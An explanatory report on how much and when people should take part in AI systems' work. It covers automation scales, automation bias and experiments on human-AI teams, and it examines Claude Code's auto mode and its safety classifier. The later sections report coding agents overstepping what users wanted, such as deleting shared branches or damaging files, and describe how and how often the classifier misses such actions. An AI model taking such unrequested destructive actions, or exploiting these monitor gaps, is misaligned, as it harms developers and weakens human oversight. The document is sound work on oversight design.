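# Human-in-the-loop design in AI systems: how the amount and timing of human involvement affect efficiency and control

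## What human involvement means and how it varies

Human-in-the-loop design means choosing where people take part in an automated system's work and what they may decide at each point. Engineers faced these choices in aircraft and chemical plants decades before they faced them in AI. The choices have become more pressing with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

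Designers choose how much people are involved in a system and when. The degree of involvement depends on the share of the system's steps or decisions that include a person, and on how much that person decides. People can take part while engineers design or train the system, before it acts, while it works or after it has finished. Both choices involve a tradeoff that Cheng and Cheng (2026) describe in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*: constant human intervention cancels the time that automation saves, while too little raises the risk of wrong or unsafe actions.

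### One assistant, four arrangements

Suppose an AI assistant pays a company's invoices by reading each bill, matching it to an order and sending the money. In one month, 400 invoices arrive and the assistant gets 8 wrong, for instance by paying a duplicate.

The company could have a clerk approve each payment before it is made. At two minutes an invoice, the month's approvals would take more than 13 hours. Or the clerk could approve a plan. Every Monday the assistant would list the week's payments, and once the clerk approved the list, it would make them all without further review. This takes far less time, but the clerk sees only the list, so if the assistant misreads an account number on Wednesday, the clerk won't catch the error before the payment is made.

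The clerk could also watch the payments as they go out and interrupt when one looks wrong. Finally, the clerk could read a sample of last month's payments, after the money has gone. A random sample of 40 takes 80 minutes to read and contains, on average, fewer than one of the 8 wrong payments.

The degree and timing of human involvement can vary independently. A clerk who reads all 400 invoices at the end of the month is heavily involved, but late. A clerk who approves only payments above €10,000 is involved early but rarely.

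### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot complete a step until a person acts, as when a clerk must approve each payment. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human is out of the loop when nobody takes part in a step or stands ready to stop it.

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from manual control engineering. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers who studied flying, driving and gun-aiming treated the person at the controls as one element in a continuous feedback loop. A pilot sees that the aircraft has drifted, moves the stick, sees the result and moves the stick again. "In the loop" was literal, because the feedback loop was incomplete without the pilot.

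The distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop comes from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those supervised by an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop). Both the 2012 report and a later Human Rights Watch briefing paper (2013) also count a weapon as fully autonomous if it nominally has an operator on the loop but supervision is so limited that the operator makes little difference.

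In machine learning, the phrase became looser. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that researchers apply it both to an annotator who labels the training examples a system is least certain about and to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Cheng and Cheng discuss a further objection from Natarajan and colleagues, that many systems with this label are really "AI-in-the-loop" because a person makes the decisions and the AI only supplies information. If the person decides, an evaluator should measure whether people decide better with the AI than without it, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy alone.

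### Scales of automation

Early attempts to describe human involvement more precisely put it on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table gives the levels in the form that later researchers use and illustrates them with the invoice assistant.

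| Level | What the computer does | The invoice assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk reads and pays every bill by hand |
| 2 | Presents all the options | It lists every unpaid invoice |
| 3 | Reduces the options to a few | It lists the invoices due this week |
| 4 | Recommends one option | It recommends paying one invoice today |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if a person approves | It pays after the clerk clicks "approve" |
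| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | It pays in an hour unless the clerk cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It pays and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It pays and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own criteria call for it | It pays and sends notices only about payments it classes as unusual |
| 10 | Acts without regard to people | It pays, with no notice and no way to object |

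The 1978 version began slightly differently. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), its lowest levels describe a person who does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision.

A single number is too coarse to describe how automated a system is, because designers can automate each of its functions to a different extent. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. An invoice assistant might read bills and detect duplicates without help, let a clerk choose which to pay, and then send the transfer automatically.

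The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the scale itself. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he called it "mind-limiting" because a single line makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He saw the same unnecessary trade-off in the car industry's six levels for self-driving vehicles, and proposed separate axes for automation and human control so that a designer can aim for high levels of both. An invoice assistant could offer both if it paid every bill unaided while the clerk set spending caps, saw each payment and could recall any of them for a day. The two-axis framework does not establish whether real systems achieve both, which has to be tested.

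Researchers still use the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) examined 36 publications on software in which a person and a program explore data together, and found only five of the levels in them. Twenty of the 36 described systems that offered the user a few options. The most automated system acted by itself and then informed the user.

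### Approving and correcting

Baum and Laux argue that levels 5 and 6 differ in kind, although the scale does not show this. At level 5 the person is what they call a gate, because the process stops until the person acts. At level 6 the person is a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. They call the approver's role constitutive because the approval is part of what produces the output, while the person with the veto has a corrective role.

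A missing approver delays the work, while a missing corrector lets errors through. If the clerk who approves payments falls ill, no supplier gets paid. If the clerk who holds a one-hour veto falls ill, every payment goes out, including the 8 wrong ones. Distraction has the same effects, except that a distracted approver may also let errors through by continuing to approve payments without checking them.

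A person can correct a system in real time, by watching and interrupting; with delay, by reviewing logs and changing how the system handles later cases; or in advance, by setting limits for a running system and revising them in light of its behaviour. Baum and Laux call all three "on the loop", a much broader use of the phrase than its classic sense of live watching. In their example of a car, the driver must confirm each lane change and can override the route the car chooses. Emergency braking happens too fast for a person to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are.

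On this account, correction is real-time if the person can step in before the output takes effect, and delayed if they can't. If the invoice assistant holds all payments until the clerk has read the day's list at five o'clock, the clerk can still stop a wrong one. If it pays at noon, before the clerk has read the list, the clerk can only prevent later mistakes.

The label for a person's involvement depends on what counts as one decision. When a clerk approves an AI assistant's payment plan for the week, the clerk is in the loop for the plan, since nothing happens without approval, but the assistant then makes each payment without the clerk.

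Neither position guarantees that the person exercises any judgement. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared corrector can protect people better than a perfunctory approver, and they interpret the human-oversight rule in the EU AI Act accordingly. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how either role performs.

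They also ask whether the person could reach the same judgement without the system. A clerk who opens the original invoice can, but one who sees only the assistant's summary will miss any error the summary leaves out. For this reason alone, two approval steps that look identical on a flowchart can differ widely in how many errors they catch.

### Efficiency and control

Human involvement affects both efficiency and control, which a designer has to weigh against each other. Efficiency covers the time a task takes, the amount of work completed and the cost, including reviewers' wages. Control covers how many errors people stop and whether they can halt the system and undo what it has done.

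The basic measure of control is the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong outputs that a reviewer stops. A clerk who stops 6 of 8 wrong payments has a catch rate of 75%. If the same clerk also blocks 20 correct payments, the catch rate stays the same, but suppliers wait for their money and efficiency falls. The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because somebody has to find the errors the reviewer missed. Researchers can find them by planting known errors or by auditing the cases later.

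People lose control of a system when they can no longer notice, stop or reverse what it does in time. Being able to stop an action is different from being able to reverse it. A clerk can cancel a scheduled payment the day before it goes out, but may never recover money already sent to a fraudster. Late checking therefore suits work that people can easily undo, and the case for approval in advance gets stronger as actions become harder to reverse.

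### Relying too much and too little

Whether human involvement improves control depends on how people respond to the system's output. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Both are behaviours, while trust is an attitude, so a clerk may distrust the system and still approve everything because the queue is long.

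In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation misuse and under-reliance disuse. They linked misuse to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions, and found that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. Suppose that 10 invoices in 10,000 are fraudulent, and that an alarm flags all 10 along with 2% of the honest ones. The clerk receives about 210 alarms, about 200 of them false, and might understandably dismiss them all unread, including the 10 real ones.

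Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself. It can affect even people who have full authority to decide. Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen, who found in 2019 that showing people an algorithm's risk assessment can change their decisions, sometimes making those decisions less accurate or less fair.

The bias also complicates a common plan for reducing human involvement over time. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approvals of similar actions may indicate that the system can safely take those actions alone. But a clerk who has stopped reading invoices leaves the same approval record as one who read them all and found nothing wrong. The record therefore supports more automation only if somebody also knows what share of errors the clerk catches.

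Relying too little on automation also causes problems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The same paper reports a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

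### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to handle the exceptions. Bainbridge argued that designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them every task that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks include the hardest interventions, and automation has taken away the practice people need for them.

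Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need a current picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but a person called in during an emergency has no such time. The process also behaves unusually in an emergency, so the person who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

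Bainbridge also warned that the first people to monitor an automated plant relied on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would not have.

Watching is also hard to sustain. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to Mackworth in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The task also gets harder as the machine improves. If the invoice assistant's errors fall from 8 a month to 1, the clerk must find that one among 399 correct payments.

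Even an alert human monitor may be unable to judge a computer's decisions. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can check its decisions as fast as it makes them. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how useful that judgement is as a check. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

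The vigilance findings concern people who watch passively, so they apply less directly to someone who must act on every case. Frequent approvals keep a person active but bring approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many requests, most of them harmless. Bainbridge's concerns also still apply outside the control room. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists over-reliance, automation bias and the erosion of skills among the problems of generative AI, but the chapter is an overview and does not measure how common they are.

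The remedies that Bainbridge considered mostly sacrifice some of the efficiency gained from automation. Operators could run the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. If a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if faster methods exist. The most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Bainbridge ruled out relying on people to respond to failures that unfold within seconds. A plant where such failures can happen needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

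## What pooled experiments show about people working with AI

Bainbridge explained why people struggle to supervise a machine that decides better than they do. More recent experiments give the same task to people alone, to an AI system alone, and to people who can see the AI's output. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

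*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate an average effect. The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted a paper only if it reported how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes.

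The effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. This puts measures such as accuracy and quality on one scale. A positive value means the combination of people and AI did better than what it was compared with.

Human-AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the first result human augmentation and reserve "synergy" for combinations that beat both the person and the AI. A company that only compares its staff with and without AI would see the gain but could miss that the AI would have done better alone.

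The second comparison gave very different results in different groups of experiments:

| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
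| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Results differ much more sharply depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show this difference between two tasks that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

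Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply to people who decide every case with AI advice, and provide little evidence about people who watch a running system or check a sample afterwards. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive but not statistically significant.

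Journals may be more likely to publish studies in which AI helps people, which would inflate the gain of 0.64 over people working alone. The preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reports signs of this bias in that comparison, but none in the comparison with whichever does better alone, people or AI.

### Why a combination can beat the person and lose to the AI

Suppose a clerk and an AI assistant each judge whether 100 suspicious invoices are fraudulent. The clerk judges 70 correctly and the assistant 85. Both are right on 60 invoices, only the assistant is right on 25, only the clerk is right on 10, and both are wrong on 5.

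Now the clerk sees the assistant's answers and makes the final decision. They disagree about 35 invoices. Only the assistant is right on 25 of these, and the clerk accepts its answer on 15. Only the clerk is right on the other 10, and the clerk keeps their own answer on 7. Together they get 60 + 15 + 7 = 82 invoices right, which is 12 more than the clerk alone and 3 fewer than the assistant alone.

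The loss comes from the clerk's overrides. The clerk rejected the assistant's answer 17 times, correctly 7 times and wrongly 10 times. A person working with an AI beats the AI alone only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones.

For the clerk and the assistant to do better together than either does alone, they must make different errors. If the clerk were never right where the assistant was wrong, overriding the assistant could not help, and the best result would be the assistant's own 85. The clerk must also be able to tell which answer to follow. A clerk who always chose correctly would get 95 invoices right, compared with at most 85 for either partner alone.

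*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI can make the same errors because they may draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how much their errors can overlap before combining their judgements stops helping, and reports that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had limited effect.

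### Dermatologists and an AI that cites its sources

A study of 46 dermatology doctors illustrates both conditions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), each doctor first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. CORA is a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

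| Who was right at first | Decisions | Doctor right after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The doctors were right in 48 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, so their errors did differ. Following whichever of the two was right each time would have given 94% accuracy. But the doctors kept 31 correct answers by resisting CORA's wrong advice, and missed 61 by not taking its correct advice.

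Doctors had trouble telling when to follow the AI system CORA, perhaps because they relied on its citations. When a doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought a citation supported CORA's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the study did not vary the citations at random, so it can't show that the citations caused the difference.

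People may judge an AI's answers better once they learn how often it is right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in studies that told participants whether their decisions were correct. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. In many jobs, such feedback arrives late or never, as when a clerk pays a fraudulent invoice that nobody discovers.

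### Whether the pattern held with newer AI

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, examined generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people or AI working alone. Removing outlying experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

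The two figures rest on very different amounts of evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most studies of generative AI cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis strengthens a hint from the old one that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers treat this link as exploratory.

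In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The trial did not test why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

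A second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors cases about treatment and testing. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 did help in this trial, raising scores by 6.5 percentage points but adding about two minutes to each case. The Medical Economics article *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making but don't replace it* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 did only as well as GPT-4 alone.

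To improve how doctors and AI work together, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its view with the doctor's and criticise both. The 70 doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the AI and the pairs was not statistically significant, but the AI's average is based on only 30 responses, according to the 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*.

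The order of work affected the AI as well as the doctors. When GPT-4 received the doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases that Everett and colleagues sampled. When it answered first, the figure was 3%. An AI that copies a person's answer is less likely to catch the errors in it, so a designer who wants an independent check should withhold that answer until the AI has given its own.

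Other medical evidence is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled ten studies and found higher combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, but no overall saving of time. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people working with it did not always do better than the AI. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model cleared for medical use in Europe, in which doctors became faster but no more accurate at diagnosing rheumatic disease.

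The clearest exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to quiz questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and the language model GPT-4o alone answered 71%. People who could converse with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that scored 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

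Riedl and Weidmann attribute the gain to conversation. They applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice and could not reply. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. But conversation can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in the GPT-4 trials could also converse with the model and did not outperform it. Another possible reason is that people had more AI errors to correct on the quiz, where GPT-4o scored 71%, than on the diagnostic cases, where GPT-4 scored 92%.

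If so, better models will make it harder for people to improve on the AI's accuracy. The models in these trials are already old. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout in the doctors' study, but when Chanda and colleagues ran it on GPT-5, it correctly answered 93% of 2,207 questions from the same collection. To improve accuracy by overriding a system that good, a doctor would have to be right far more often than the doctors in the study were.

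### Reasons to involve a person besides accuracy

Average accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose an AI alone makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, 2 of them fatal, while a doctor working with it makes 15, none fatal. The combination is less accurate, but most hospitals would prefer it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this problem in radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful, and suggest measures that weight each error by the harm it does. They also note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between a person working with AI and the same person working alone, and people usually do better with AI.

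Some reasons for involving people would remain even if the AI never did worse than a person. Someone has to answer for a decision, which includes explaining it and repairing any harm it causes. A patient who consents to surgery needs to understand the risks and be free to refuse, however accurate the AI's recommendation is. A person wrongly denied a benefit needs someone with the authority to reopen the case, even if the system is accurate on average.

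Not all of these reasons require a person to approve every output. Consent has to come before treatment, but an appeal comes after a decision, and only when someone disputes it. A manager can take responsibility for a system by setting its limits, auditing its results and stopping it when it fails. If case-by-case approval lowers accuracy, an organisation could let the AI decide routine cases and have its staff handle explanations and appeals. That would work only where a wrong decision can still be reversed when someone appeals.

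## Approving each action of a coding agent

The most direct way to keep a person in the loop is to require their approval for everything a system does. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software, worked this way by default until 2026. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. Under that default, it waited for the developer's approval before each edit or command.

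In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most paid plans to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks risky actions instead of the developer. The company's data suggest that the change reduced control only slightly, because most people approved even an obviously dangerous command. But Anthropic sells the product, and its tests did not measure careful reviewers separately.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking

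Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes the old default as safe but impractical for long tasks. A developer could not start a large job and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for approval.

Developers had two ways to avoid the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do little damage. But a sandbox takes work to maintain, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. They could instead use a setting called "dangerously skip permissions", which removes the prompts without replacing them.

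Many developers chose not to approve every action, although this was the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

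Auto mode began as a preview for teams. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions of Claude Code default to it on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Developers can switch back to approving each action, which is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Anthropic staff told the programmer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

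### How auto mode decides

Auto mode takes each action through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. Claude Code applies the developer's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt for it. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule so broad that it would let through almost every command.
2. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. Developers can inspect and undo these edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
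3. A separate AI model, called the classifier, judges the remaining actions before they run. These include most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes when the developer approves the action in question.

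The developer is now on the loop for most actions. The fifth step is a deferral, which puts the developer back in the loop when the agent repeatedly attempts actions that the classifier blocks.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and prepares to delete them. The classifier is meant to block this, because the deletion can't be undone and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

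The classifier sees the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. The logic is the same as hiding a doctor's diagnosis from an AI that is supposed to give an independent opinion.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

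People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

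If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and it requires a person to answer every prompt.

The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught 6. The calculation assumes that people would be as attentive with a classifier as without one. They might check less because they rely on it, or more because they have fewer prompts to read.

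The results also show approval fatigue. People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of the decline might be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the late testers.

Fatigue within a session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands at the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their normal work, or not understood the commands. They also had little to lose, while a developer working on their own project knows which files matter and would suffer if the agent deleted them. The catch rate in real work could therefore be higher than 13.6%.

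The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, so the comparison covers only control. A useless classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Careful reviewers

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study can't separate careful reviewers from careless ones. An average of 13.6% could mean that everyone reads about one prompt in seven, or that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. In the second case, an organisation could get much better results by choosing its reviewers well.

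In its March account, Anthropic calls the change to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and warns against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August announcement still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

But developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

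Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported reviewing six of the seven types of action in the survey less carefully than other developers did.

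Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without scrutiny. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether developers would catch a dangerous command. It still suggests that a company can't assume its best code reviewers also read the permission prompts.

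### Approval fatigue in everyday work

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Even careful review can produce a high approval rate. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who rejects every harmful command and no others will approve 99.9% of commands.

Users respond differently when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans, so they evidently read at least some of what the agent shows them. But a developer may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people spot a harmful step. Experiments on plan review measure that directly.

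Part of the problem is that some prompts contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action, and a few reports fell into both groups. For instance, a prompt to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Even a well-rested reviewer could miss the danger if the prompt shows only the script's name.

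In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar decline in people who review an agent's finished code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later half. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code as they gained experience, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

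Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. However, the study did not measure code quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during this time. If the agents' code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. The drop in comments fits fatigue somewhat better, although better code also needs fewer comments.

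According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An approval record alone is therefore a poor reason to give an agent more freedom.

### Harm and output in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and others in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all of them for review, and the users had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

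These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 manual and 72 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include flagging rates.

The users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage, and this would make manual approval look worse than it is. The grading is also uncertain because a model decided how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. The planted-command experiment avoids these problems because the people and the classifier judged the same commands.

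Anthropic reports that auto-mode users at its team and enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests. Developers who adopt a new mode early may already be the most productive, so auto mode may not have caused all of the difference. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

More code also means more work for whoever reviews it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Developers may spend some of the time they save on approving commands reviewing finished code instead. If they rush that review too, they lose both checks on the agent's work.

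### What the classifier misses

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but in practice it is often unclear whether the developer has agreed to an action. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed about 9 of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a pull request, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

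Some of the misses result from trading control for efficiency. The classifier's first pass is fast and leans towards blocking, and its second reasons at length about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, adding the second pass cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the second pass also allowed some actions that the first had rightly stopped, which raised the miss rate on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

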